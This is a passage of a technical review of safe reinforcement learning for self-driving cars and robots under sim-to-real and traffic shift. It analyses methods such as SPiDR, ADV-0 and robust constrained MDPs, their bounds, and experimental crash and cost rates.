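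For KL sets, the number also grows with 1/(ρζ)², where ρ is the radius and ζ is the smallest nonzero probability in the simulator. If the rarest manoeuvre has a probability of one in 1,000, the 1/ζ² factor alone is a million. Including rare behaviour in the simulator keeps KL divergences finite but makes this bound much larger.

Ganguly and Ghosh also show that a policy that depends only on the present state can be strictly worse than one with memory, even when the set is rectangular. The best action may depend on how much of the allowance the policy has already used, so their algorithm adds the remaining allowance to the state. For a car with a limit on hard braking, the state would include a count of the hard braking so far. If the only limited event is a collision that ends the drive, the policy doesn't need a count.

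An opponent that can change the dynamics at every step can exploit what the policy remembers, while one that must keep them fixed for a whole drive cannot. The paper gives an example of a policy that exactly meets its constraint when the dynamics are fixed but violates it when they can change. The paper's guarantee covers changing dynamics, and therefore fixed ones too.

### SPiDR and the limits of domain randomisation

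Most engineers who move robots from simulation to reality use domain randomisation. They vary the simulator's settings, such as friction or motor strength, and train one policy across all the versions. Adding a cost limit keeps the average cost across the versions at or below d. Robots trained this way often work well, but the cost can still exceed d in some versions, and real conditions may be worse than any simulated version.

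*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, either of which can lead to a state where every later step incurs a cost of 1 and earns a reward of 1. Suppose the chance of entering that state in the simulators is 55% for one action and 50% for the other, and the cost limit corresponds to a 55% chance. Domain randomisation picks the 55% action because it earns more reward. If both chances are five percentage points higher in reality, that action exceeds the limit and only the other is safe. The same failure occurs however small the gap between the simulators and reality is, because the limit in the example shrinks with the gap.

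SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", starts from a bound on this kind of error. The bound uses the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that the outcomes of one distribution must be moved to obtain the other. Suppose a lorry is always 20 metres behind the car after a given step in the simulator and always 19 metres behind on the road. The TV is 1 because the outcomes never coincide, but W is only 1 metre.

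The proof splices drives together, as the simulation lemma does, with each drive starting in a simulator ξ, with dynamics P_ξ, and switching to the real dynamics P′. If V is the expected future cost in reality, each simulated step adds an error equal to the discounted difference between the averages of V under P′ and P_ξ. The simulation lemma bounds that difference by the TV and the range of V. SPiDR's Lemma 4.1 instead assumes that V changes by at most L_C per unit of distance between states. Shifting outcomes by an average distance W then changes the average of V by at most L_C × W. Adding up the steps and averaging over the simulators gives

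J_C(π, P′) ≤ E_ξ[ J_C(π, P_ξ) ] + (γ L_C / (1 − γ)) × average W(P_ξ, P′)

If moving the lorry by a metre changes the expected future cost by at most 0.002, and the one-metre error recurs at every step, the added term is about 0.2 at γ = 0.99, compared with 9,900 under the simulation lemma. But this improvement depends entirely on L_C, which is determined by the steepest change in expected future cost anywhere. If one centimetre separates a certain miss from a certain crash, L_C is 100 per metre and the added term is again 9,900.

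### From the lemma to a penalty

Based on the lemma, SPiDR accounts in advance for the simulator's possible errors by adding a penalty to the cost of each step, proportional to the largest W between any of the simulators and reality. Theorem 4.2 states that if a policy's average penalised cost over the simulators is at most d, its expected cost in reality is also at most d.

A penalty of γ L_C W per step is enough for the proof. The paper's formula has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which keeps the theorem true but makes the penalty 100 times larger at γ = 0.99. In the two-action example, the smaller penalty adds 4.95 to the total cost of either action, which rules out the risky one and leaves the safe one exactly at its limit of 54.45. The extra factor would rule out both.

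Nobody can calculate the penalty, because it depends on the real dynamics. SPiDR replaces it with λ × v(s, a), where λ is a chosen weight. At each step, n simulators predict the next state from the same state s and action a, and v is the variance of their predictions, summed over the components of the state. If three simulators with different tyre grip predict speeds of 19, 20 and 21 metres per second and agree on everything else, v is about 0.67. If all three predict 20, v is zero, even if the real car would be travelling at 15.

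The appendix proves that the variance can stand in for W if the real dynamics lie within a small KL divergence of the simulators' average and the predictions never agree completely. The resulting bound on W contains a multiple of v, a multiple of that KL divergence, and terms that shrink as n grows. Because v can never fall below some minimum, a large enough λ covers all of them. The KL condition resembles the assumption behind ADV-0's certificate, and it fails in the same way if something happens on the road that no simulator can produce.

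Variance can also come from chance rather than from errors in the simulators. In the two-action example all the simulators are identical, so v comes only from chance in the next state. It is 0.2475 for the risky action and 0.25 for the safe one, so the safe action receives a slightly larger penalty. The method then works only if λ is exactly 19.8. A lower value lets the policy choose the risky action some of the time and break the limit in reality, and a higher value leaves no policy that qualifies. The example is extreme because its safe action has no margin, but the same problem can arise in traffic. A mistake that all the simulators share adds nothing to v, but a driver who yields half the time produces a large v even if the simulators predict that behavior perfectly.

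The value of v also depends on units. Recording speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second multiplies its variance by about 13, so a λ chosen for one simulator does not carry over to another that uses different units.

### Tests on a model car and a walking robot

As and colleagues first trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another. In the RaceCar task, a small car has to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena, and faster collisions with obstacles incur a larger penalty. The training simulator ignored the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them and a detailed motor model. SPiDR was the only method that kept the penalty within the limit. The other three methods exceeded it: training in one standard simulator, domain randomisation, and RAMU, a robust method without a formal safety guarantee.

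Policies trained with domain randomisation still broke the limit after the researchers widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Varying one setting compensates poorly for physics that the simulator leaves out.

Five other simulated tasks, four of them with robots that walk, run or balance a pole, gave similar results. SPiDR met the limit in every task, while domain randomisation met it in none. In every task, the average penalty was at least as large as the rise in cost from training to test, though only just in the humanoid task. In the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of simulators, n, eight were enough to stay within the limit, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

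They then tried the policies on two physical robots, with five trials on a remote-controlled car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot:

- **Remote-controlled car.** The task was the same as in simulation, and a motion-capture system measured the car's position. SPiDR met the limit with λ = 45. Domain randomisation met it in simulation and far exceeded it on the real car. It also earned less reward, because its faster driving often overshot the goal.
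- **Unitree Go1.** The robot had to follow commands to walk and turn, with a cost of 1 whenever a joint came too close to the end of its range. SPiDR met the limit and completed every trial without falling, while domain randomisation again met the limit only in simulation. RAMU followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but it had trained in a single simulator without randomisation, which probably explains most of the difference.

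The researchers also tried simply lowering the limit in simulation, to 7.5 and then to 0. This reduced the real car's cost but did not bring it within the limit. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm could not find a policy that complied, which is similar to what Wagner and colleagues found. SPiDR's penalty is more selective because it is high only where the predictions spread out.

Among the methods here, these are the most direct tests of a safety guarantee on real hardware. Five trials are enough to reveal a policy that regularly exceeds its limit, but too few to measure rare failures. The obstacles also stayed still, so SPiDR was tested on differences between training and reality in the car's own physics, but not in the behavior of other drivers.

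### What engineers must know in advance

Robust constraints require a set that contains the real dynamics. RCPO's theorem takes this set as given, and in the experiments the researchers chose its radius by hand, using values of 0.1 and 0.15. Mankowitz and colleagues describe choosing the set by hand as common practice, since engineers often know which properties of a machine vary. This is reasonable for a pole whose length may differ by a few centimetres, but it is much harder for the probability that a lorry driver will brake.

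SPiDR does not require engineers to specify a set of dynamics that contains the real ones, but its penalty weight λ must be large enough to cover the gap between simulation and reality, which is also unknown. In the paper's procedure, engineers first choose λ in simulation so that the penalty is about as large as the cost. They then test on the real robot, starting with the largest value in a plausible range, and lower λ until the measured cost is close to the limit. The policy is safe on its first real drive only if that starting value is high enough.

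This is sensible for a model car, because hitting an obstacle does little damage. Each time engineers lowered λ for a road car, they would need a very large number of drives to show that its collision rate was still below a strict limit. Engineers who never test on the road can't make this check, so their choice of λ is a guess about the simulator's errors, just as the choice of a radius is.

A set has the advantage that outsiders can examine it. A regulator could determine whether a given set includes traffic in which 80% of drivers make room, whereas a value such as λ = 45 is meaningful only for one simulator and its units.

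### Do rectangular sets describe traffic?

Rectangular sets let other drivers change character from one moment to the next. Suppose a car meets the same driver twice during a merge. An aggressive driver causes a crash 2% of the time in the first encounter and never in the second, while a hesitant driver causes a crash only in the second, also 2% of the time. Either driver has a 2% crash rate overall. A rectangular set also includes a driver who is aggressive first and hesitant later, whose crash rate is about 4%. The certificate is still valid because the set includes the real drivers along with unrealistic ones, but the car must be twice as careful as necessary. This excess caution grows with the number of encounters.

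The choice of distance causes a different problem. As Ganguly and Ghosh note, a total variation (TV) set allows a little probability to move to any state. During a merge, a lorry 100 metres away could then appear beside the car a tenth of a second later. Their reward guarantee compares the policy only with others that meet the constraint on every possible path. If such jumps can break the constraint, no policy qualifies and the guarantee is vacuous. A KL set around the simulator excludes everything the simulator cannot produce. This rules out impossible jumps, but also real events missing from the simulator, such as a van reversing along the hard shoulder.

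Ganguly and colleagues make a broader objection, arguing that a fixed uncertainty set cannot capture how other drivers react to the car. In a lane merge, for example, an aggressive move may provoke another driver to block, while hesitation may encourage the driver to accelerate. The claim goes too far, because the dynamics already give the probabilities of the next state for each action the car takes, and a rectangular set allows the worst response to be chosen separately for each action. The set can therefore include a driver who reacts in both of these ways, provided it is wide enough in those situations. The difficulty is deciding how wide to make it when recordings contain few examples of such responses.

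Their own algorithm, RHC-UCRL, replaces the set with an adversary that chooses actions. It learns how the scene responds to both the policy and the adversary, and they prove that the average shortfall in reward and the average violation per episode shrink towards zero as training continues, provided the learned model becomes accurate quickly enough. The bound contains a constant raised to the power of the number of steps, so even if that constant were only 2, a merge of 90 steps would give a factor of about 10²⁷. The experiments cover two simple simulated tasks, a cart balancing a pole and a pendulum. With a cost limit of 30 on the cart task, RHC-UCRL stayed below the limit, while a version without the constraint went above it after about 1,000 episodes and stayed there.

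### What caution costs in reward

Preparing for bad dynamics does not always lower reward. R3C and RCPO earned more than ordinary methods when the dynamics changed, and with SPiDR the model car reached its goal more reliably because it drove more slowly. In these cases, the less careful policies were failing at the task as well as breaking the limit.

Robust training hurts performance when the set or penalty allows for far more variation than actually occurs. In one of R3C's walking tasks, the robust policies kept their cost well below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues took as a sign that the policies might be too conservative. Ganguly and Ghosh give an example in which a policy that must meet its constraint on every possible path gets no reward, while one that must meet it only on average gets a reward of 0.5.

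In the merge example, allowing for more uncertainty can sharply reduce how often the car merges. Suppose the car hits a tenth of the drivers who refuse to make room, has a collision limit of 1%, and can skip a merge by taking another route. If training assumes the simulator is right and 10% of drivers refuse, the car can attempt every merge. With a KL radius of 0.044, the set allows for up to 20% refusing, and the car can attempt only half of its merges unless it learns to merge more carefully. With a radius of 0.51, the set allows for up to 50% refusing, and the car can attempt only one merge in five. If real drivers then behave exactly like the simulated ones, the car's collision rate is 0.2%, and it skips four out of five merges even though it could have attempted them all within the limit.

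## What happens in driving experiments when traffic changes?

Researchers have used constrained policy optimisation to train simulated cars since at least 2020. That year's Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization added a neural network that estimates risk and let several copies of the car explore at once, in lane-keeping and intersection tasks. It is a different method from the projection-based algorithm, also abbreviated PCPO, that Sun and colleagues compared with RCPO. A group in Munich wrote traffic rules as constraints and trained policies on highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorway traffic.

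More recent studies train a policy under one set of conditions and test it under another. Some change how other drivers behave, and others change the dataset, the sensors or the vehicle.

### Changing how other drivers behave

The experiments in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* come closest to the traffic shift that the paper's certificate addresses. After training on 400 Waymo scenes in the MetaDrive simulator, each policy drove through 100 new scenes in five kinds of traffic. In the first kind, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the other four, a generator steered a vehicle into conflict with the policy's car. The generators were ADV-0's own, the published methods CAT and SAGE, and a hand-written rule that makes a vehicle cut in or brake in front of the car. The roads, starting positions and sensors on the policy's car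 stayed the same.

The researchers compared five kinds of training traffic. For each, they trained policies with six learning algorithms and five random seeds, which makes 30 policies. The table gives the average share of drives with a crash:

| Training traffic | Recorded | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Hand-written rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 0.159 | 0.289 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0.240 |
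| ADV-0 without generator updates | 0.167 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.270 | 0.239 | 0.258 |
| CAT | 0.183 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.307 | 0.261 | 0.279 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.201 | 0.331 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.279 | 0.287 |
| Recorded | 0.209 | 0.374 | 0.368 | 0.339 | 0.310 | 0.320 |

The bottom row shows that policies trained only on recorded traffic crashed more often when traffic behaviour changed, from 21% of recorded scenes to 37% of the same scenes with ADV-0's adversary. In a separate test, a rule-based driver's collision rate also rose, from 19% to 46%.

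Training with ADV-0 gave the lowest crash rate in every column. Against attacks from CAT or the hand-written rule, policies trained with ADV-0 crashed less often than policies trained on those same attacks. Training against hostile drivers also reduced crashes in ordinary recorded traffic by 24%, though the policies still crashed in about one recorded scene in six.

Updating the generator during training lowered the average crash rate from 0.258 to 0.240, but more than half of that reduction came from one learning algorithm, TD3, whose rate fell from 0.314 to 0.255. With GRPO, the rate barely changed, from 0.237 to 0.235.

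Training against an adversary can also make a policy worse. In one TD3 experiment, the researchers trained the generator against the initial policy and then left it unchanged. The resulting policies crashed in 38% of drives, compared with 34% for policies trained without an adversary. The generator probably kept targeting weaknesses the policy no longer had, which would support ADV-0's approach of updating the generator throughout training.

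All the policies drove through the same 100 test scenes. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the absolute rates depend heavily on which scenes the researchers chose. With a true crash rate of 0.24, a different random choice of 100 scenes would typically shift the measured rate by about 0.04. Training with more random seeds does not reduce this uncertainty.

### The cost limit made little difference

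Two of the six algorithms, PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag, are constrained versions of two others, PPO and SAC. Comparing each pair shows what the cost limit added. The figures below are averages over the five kinds of test traffic, and the cost also counts leaving the road:

| Algorithm | Crash rate, recorded training | Crash rate, ADV-0 training | Cost, recorded training | Cost, ADV-0 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
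| PPO | 0.354 | 0.248 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.323 | 0.236 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SAC | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.307 | 0.239 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Adding the limit changed the crash rate by at most three percentage points, and in one case the rate went up. Cost, which the limit is supposed to control, was higher with the limit in three of the four comparisons. Changing the training traffic lowered the crash rate more, by 7 to 11 percentage points, whether or not the algorithm had a limit.

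The experiment is weak evidence against constraints in general, because the constrained policies exceeded their limits of 0.4 and 0.3. It shows what happens when Lagrangian training fails to enforce a limit, and a policy that kept its cost below 0.3 might have done better when traffic changed. But the experiment does not support the assumption that training with PPO-Lag or SAC-Lag makes a policy safer.

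Crashes made up less than half of the safety cost. In recorded traffic, policies trained with ADV-0 had an average cost of 0.48 and a crash rate of 0.159. If each violation counted once, these policies left the road about twice as often as they hit something, so counting only collisions would miss most of their failures.

### Motion planners and rare recorded scenes

The researchers also applied ADV-0 to two motion planners, which choose a path for the next few seconds and leave the steering to a separate controller. PlanTF scores several candidate paths, while SMART builds a path piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Both were first trained to imitate recorded driving.

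Further training with ADV-0 reduced PlanTF's average crash rate from 0.357 to 0.263 and SMART's from 0.396 to 0.305. In recorded traffic the reduction was only about 10%, from 0.220 to 0.199 for PlanTF and from 0.255 to 0.230 for SMART. The paper compares each planner only with its earlier version, not with one given the same extra training in recorded traffic, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the adversary.

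For a final test, the researchers picked out dangerous or unusual scenes from 500 more Waymo recordings. They chose scenes with vehicles less than 0.4 seconds from colliding, vehicles crossing the same spot within a second of each other, very hard braking or jerky driving, or rare types of movement. The car drove through these scenes in the MetaDrive simulator, so although the recordings are real and the paper describes the scenes as real-world tests, the results don't show how the car would perform with real sensors, tyres or brakes.

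In one version of this test the other vehicles could react to the car, using standard rules for following and changing lanes:

| Training traffic | Drives with a near miss | Time in which only very hard braking would prevent a crash |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63% | 34% |
| Hand-written rule | 74% | 49% |
| CAT | 83% | 45% |
| Recorded | 90% | 70% |

The near-miss figures are hard to interpret because they exclude drives that ended in a collision, and the results for these scenes don't include a crash rate. A policy could have fewer near misses simply because it crashed more often. ADV-0 also ranks first on the braking figures, which don't have this problem. But each category holds only 3% to 7% of the recordings, which is between 16 and 37 scenes if those percentages are shares of the 500.

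### Moving to a different dataset

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested how constrained policies perform on a dataset they were not trained on. They trained each policy on either 5,000 scenes from Waymo or 5,000 Boston scenes from the nuPlan dataset, then tested it in MetaDrive on 1,000 new scenes from both datasets, without further training.

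This shift is broader than a change in driver behaviour. The Waymo scenes have more vehicles on average (85 versus 52), longer routes (130 metres versus 90) and more intersections. The dynamics therefore change, and so do the starting situations, which the simulation lemma does not cover.

All five learning algorithms (CPO, PPO-Lag, P3O, TRPO-PID and OnCRPO) had a cost limit. TRPO-PID adjusts the penalty on cost with a feedback controller, and OnCRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost. Each collision or departure from the road added 2 to the cost, and this could happen more than once in a drive.

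The researchers also trained a second version of each policy with a warning signal. A separate network estimated how soon the next violation would happen, looking up to 60 steps ahead, and the policy received this estimate along with its sensor readings. The table shows each policy's average cost on the dataset it trained on, followed by its cost on the other one:

| Algorithm | Waymo to nuPlan | nuPlan to Waymo | Waymo to nuPlan, with warning | nuPlan to Waymo, with warning |
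|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 2.13 | 3.26 → 2.12 | 1.52 → 0.86 | 1.33 → 2.63 |
| PPO-Lag | 2.03 → 2.85 | 1.57 → 3.49 | 1.54 → 1.61 | 1.15 → 1.45 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 9.70 | 2.49 → 2.95 | 1.22 → 3.25 | 5.17 → 5.43 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 2.50 | 1.56 → 7.61 | 1.60 → 4.56 | 3.52 → 3.81 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 3.23 | 3.24 → 2.22 | 1.25 → 1.79 | 2.75 → 2.68 |

Cost rose in 15 of the 20 moves between datasets. Without the warning signal, the algorithm with the lowest cost on its training dataset had the highest cost after the move, in both directions. TRPO-PID rose from 1.15 to 9.70 and OnCRPO from 1.56 to 7.61. Low cost on the training dataset therefore did not predict low cost on the other dataset. With only five algorithms and four training runs for each, the change in rank from lowest to highest could be a coincidence, but the increases are very large.

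The warning signal lowered the cost after six of the ten moves and raised it after the other four. Its best result was with CPO, which had a cost of 0.86 on nuPlan after training on Waymo, lower than any policy trained on nuPlan itself. Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute such results to Waymo's greater variety. They recommend PPO-Lag with the warning signal where safety matters most, because its cost fell in every comparison. But after training on Waymo, it reached its destination in only 49% of its drives on nuPlan.

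OnCRPO without the warning signal, which the paper recommends for high success rates, is a worse choice. After moving from nuPlan to Waymo, it reached its destination in 90% of drives but had the highest cost of all the policies tested on Waymo. A drive counts as a success if the car arrives, even if it hit something on the way.

Many of the differences are statistically significant, but the tests compare scenes, not training runs. They show that one set of trained policies beat another on these scenes, but not that the method would win again after retraining. The paper also never states the cost limit, so readers cannot tell which policies met it, even on the dataset each was trained on.

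As a baseline for judging simulated crash rates, a car that repeated the recorded drive still had an average cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. The real drives are very unlikely to have involved so many violations, so the simulator probably adds some. These extra violations are too few to explain the policies' costs, which were at least five times higher.

### Noise in the sensors

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested sensor changes separately by adding random noise to the simulated laser readings. The traffic followed the same rules as before, but the car detected it less accurately. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with the warning signal stayed below 3.

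Bounds for changed dynamics do not cover this kind of shift, so even an engineer who had measured the traffic perfectly would have missed the increase.

The noise followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Spray from a lorry is different because it can hide a whole region or create an obstacle that isn't there. The researchers list more realistic sensor faults as future work.

### Robots that keep learning after a change

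In the driving tests so far, the policy stops learning before conditions change, but an operator could let it continue. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, studied continued learning with simulated robots. They removed legs from a running robot and later restored them, with a change every million steps. The robot had to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit, and the algorithm was told when each change occurred.

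| Algorithm | Half-cheetah: total cost | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Ant: total cost | Ant: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no cost limit | 7,368 | 0.24 | 9,181 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 886 | 0.30 |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 0.28 | 1,010 | 0.00 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 312 | 0.05 |

Forgetting is the share of the reward gained while learning to control one body that the robot has lost by the time it returns to that body. The two constrained algorithms in the table reduced cost by a factor of about 9 to 15. CPO also forgot far more than the others, losing 59% of its earlier gains with the half-cheetah. If the same happened with a car, a policy that had adapted to winter traffic would need retraining or at least retesting in spring.

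Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both robots, even though it has no cost limit. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward and discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier bodies. A fixed penalty can evidently work well when the designers find a suitable value.

It worked much less well with a robot arm that had to turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. Safe EWC completed 14% of these tasks and PPO-Lag 12%, compared with 89% for PPO. Both had much lower safety penalties than PPO, but largely because they completed so few tasks. CPO completed 85% and reduced the penalty by 39%, although the results varied so much between runs and tasks that this reduction is uncertain.

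Constraints look better in the running-robot tasks than they would on a road. Coursey and colleagues point out that a poor policy usually obeys the speed limit in these tasks because it cannot run fast enough to break it. Losing a leg therefore tends to make the robot safer for a while. A car that meets unfamiliar drivers is not protected in this way, because driving badly causes collisions.

### A van on real roads

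*Sim2Real-AD* describes one of the few tests here on a full-size vehicle. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had two simulator-trained policies drive an electric Ford van on roads in Madison, with no further training. The main differences from training were the vehicle and its sensors.

The policies had trained in the CARLA simulator in two phases. In the first, they received a perfect overhead map of the scene. In the second, about half as long, they received a rougher map that software built from a single simulated forward-facing camera. The software labelled each part of the image as road, vehicle and so on, then projected the labels onto the ground. The van used the same kind of software with a real camera. The policy chose a speed and curvature for the van's path, and a controller converted these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Fitting the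 system to the van took about half an hour.

Neither policy had a cost limit. Both learned from a reward that included judgements by a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text. In VLM-RL, the model compared each scene with fixed descriptions of a clear road and a collision. DriveVLM-RL added a second model that described specific dangers, such as a pedestrian crossing. Neither model ran in the van's control system. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded:

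| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another vehicle | 18 | 14 |
| Drive around a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, a safety driver had to intervene in four of DriveVLM-RL's attempts and 16 of VLM-RL's. Both policies used the same camera software and controller, so the difference came from what they had learned in the simulator. VLM-RL's reward had failed to teach it when to stop, and a good connection between simulator and vehicle did not make up for that.

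A separate safety layer limited the van to 15 km/h, restricted how far it could stray from its lane, and could apply the emergency brake. The results therefore describe the policy together with these protections. The true success rate is also quite uncertain, since 15 successes in 20 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%.

The van did much better on the road than the same system did in simulation, because the road tasks were short and simple. In dense CARLA traffic, DriveVLM-RL completed 57% of its test routes with the perfect map and its original controls. With the camera-based map and the new controls, it completed 27%, or eight of 30 drives. Nine drives ended in a collision and 13 ended when the car ran a red light. The drives averaged 100 metres, so there was a collision about every 330 metres.

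The policy trained in only one town, and its success rate fell to between 0% and 10% in four new CARLA towns. The rate fell this far even with the original map and controls, so the camera did not cause the drop. *Sim2Real-AD* therefore presents the road tests as evidence that a policy can move to new sensors and a new vehicle, not that it can handle new roads or denser traffic.

### What the van's transfer theorem bounds

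The theorem in *Sim2Real-AD* has the same general shape as the certificates for safety cost, but it limits the loss of reward:

expected reward on the road ≥ expected reward in simulation − C₁ ε_seg − C₂ ε_pid − C₃ TV / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_seg is the error in labelling the camera image, and ε_pid is the error in following the chosen path. TV is the total variation distance between the observations in the second phase of training and those on the road. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants.

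A bound on reward does not limit collisions. The reward combines progress, speed and several safety terms, so a policy could hit more pedestrians while losing very little reward overall. The theorem would cover safety only if the same argument were applied to a separate measure of it.

The three error terms also don't measure how other road users behave. If Madison's drivers were more aggressive than CARLA's, the van's reward could fall even if all three errors were zero. The theorem doesn't cover this shift, which ADV-0's certificate is meant to cover.

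The last term is also too large to be informative. C₃ is twice the largest reward per step, and the policies were trained with γ = 0.98, so the term equals 5,000 × TV times that reward. If rewards are never negative, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 50 times the largest reward per step. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee once TV exceeds 0.01. The experiments do not measure TV.

### Does limiting expected cost help under shift?

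In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that limits on expected cost can still permit violations, especially early in training or under distribution shift. The driving results support this argument. Constrained policies exceeded their cost limits in ADV-0's tests, and costs usually rose when the policies were moved between Waymo and nuPlan.

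It is less clear whether the limits help at all. Only ADV-0's experiments compare driving policies with and without a limit, and the difference was small. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested only constrained algorithms, so their results cannot show how an unconstrained policy would have performed. The robot experiments show a large benefit, but in tasks where the change itself often made violations less likely. The choice of training traffic has shown clearer benefits so far. Training in hostile traffic reduced crashes with every algorithm in ADV-0's tests, and the variety in Waymo's data seems to have helped some policies on nuPlan.

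For highway driving, Yan and colleagues calculate the distance the car needs to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and use this distance to choose which of up to 11 neural networks should act. They report large improvements over other methods in simulated two-lane traffic. But their system gets the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the CARLA simulator, so these tests involve no sensor error.

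### Measured costs and proved bounds

None of these driving studies compares a measured cost with a proved bound on it. SPiDR comes closest. It compares the measured cost on a model car with the limit d, but chooses the penalty weight by experiment. ADV-0 proves a bound and measures costs but does not compare the two.

The published ADV-0 results allow a rough comparison if recorded traffic stands in for real traffic. Policies trained with ADV-0 had an average cost of 0.60 against the adversary and 0.48 in recorded traffic, a drop of 0.12. The margin in Theorem B.8, about 7,300 in the earlier calculation, is so large that no result could have contradicted the theorem.

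The policies trained only on recorded traffic better show what a certificate has to achieve. Their cost rose by 0.11 and their crash rate by 0.165 when they were tested against ADV-0's adversary. A useful bound would have to be accurate to within a few hundredths to distinguish a change of this size from a harmless one.

### How far these crash rates are from a deployable level

ADV-0's best average result in recorded traffic is 0.159 crashes per nine-second scene, or about one crash every 57 seconds. The researchers chose scenes with a lot of interaction, so ordinary driving would produce fewer crashes. Recorded vehicles also keep to their paths when the car is in the way, whereas a human driver might brake. Both effects raise the rate above what it would be on a road, but neither could plausibly account for most of the gap.

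At one crash per million such scenes, the car would crash once in 2,500 hours. The crash rate would have to fall from 0.159 per scene by a factor of about 160,000 to reach that level. ADV-0 reduced the rate by 24% compared with training on recorded traffic, and it would take 44 successive reductions of that size to close the gap. Commercial driverless fleets already crash far less often than these policies, so the figures reflect small research systems, not the limits of automated driving.

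The test also has too few scenes to show that a policy is safe enough to deploy. If a policy drove through all 100 scenes without crashing, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its crash rate was below about 3%. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million scenes without a crash.

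## What can still go wrong when expected cost is within its limit?

Suppose engineers have solved every problem described so far, so that the simulator's dynamics match the road's, the bound needs no margin, and the merging car's expected cumulative cost on real roads is at most d = 0.01. The car could still drive unacceptably, because very different patterns of crashes can have the same average cost. Engineers can limit a stricter measure than the average, or add a program that overrides dangerous actions, but each remedy depends on its own assumptions about traffic.

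### Crashes late in the drive

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts about 0.13 times as much as an immediate one (0.99²⁰⁰). At ten steps a second, that is 20 seconds into the drive. A car that crashed at that point in 7% of its drives, and never otherwise, would still have an expected cost below a limit of 0.01. A collision after one minute has a weight of only 0.0024, so even a car that crashed one minute into every drive would meet the limit.

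Engineers can drop the discount, because every drive ends and so its total cost is finite without it, but the bound for changed traffic then becomes looser. Under the earlier step-by-step bound, a TV of 0.001 per step allows the crash probability on a ten-minute drive of 6,000 steps to rise by more than 99 percentage points. Discounting gives a smaller figure only because it ignores nearly all of the drive.

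### Mild and severe crashes

Suppose costs measure severity. One policy has a serious crash, with a cost of 1, in one merge out of 100. Another scrapes a neighbouring car, with a cost of 0.1, in ten merges out of 100. Both have an expected cost of 0.01 per merge, so either both policies meet a given limit on expected cost or neither does.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give a starker example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. A robot with a cost limit of 25 incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, but in one run out of ten the cost is four times the limit.

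Researchers use two measures to capture such differences. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst drives, for instance the worst 10%. In Tetteh and Fleming's example it is 100. A value-at-risk limit instead caps the probability that a drive's cost exceeds some level. The two merging policies compare as follows:

| | Serious crash in 1 of 100 | Scrape in 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
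| Expected cost | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of drives | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of drives | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a cost above 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |

The worst-10% average does not distinguish them, because it spreads the one serious crash over ten drives. Engineers therefore have to choose a tail about as rare as the crashes that worry them. They also need to grade costs by severity. If every crash has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, the worst-10% average is ten times the crash rate (for rates up to 10%), so limiting it to a given value is the same as limiting expected cost to a tenth of that value.

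### Training for the worst drives

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) adds a CVaR limit to a trust-region algorithm similar to CPO. To get a formula it can optimise, it assumes that the total cost of a drive follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. CVaR is then μ + kσ, where k is about 1.75 for the worst 10% of drives and 2.67 for the worst 1%. But crash costs don't follow a Gaussian distribution. For the policy with one serious crash in 100 merges, the formula gives a CVaR of 0.28 for the worst 1% of drives, while the true value is 1.

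*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) compared Gaussian predictions of violations with those that occurred in two simulated robot tasks. The predictions were about 30,000 times too low in one task and two million times too low in the other.

Their own algorithm, Canary, avoids the Gaussian assumption by using Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance:

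probability that a drive's cost reaches ℓ ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

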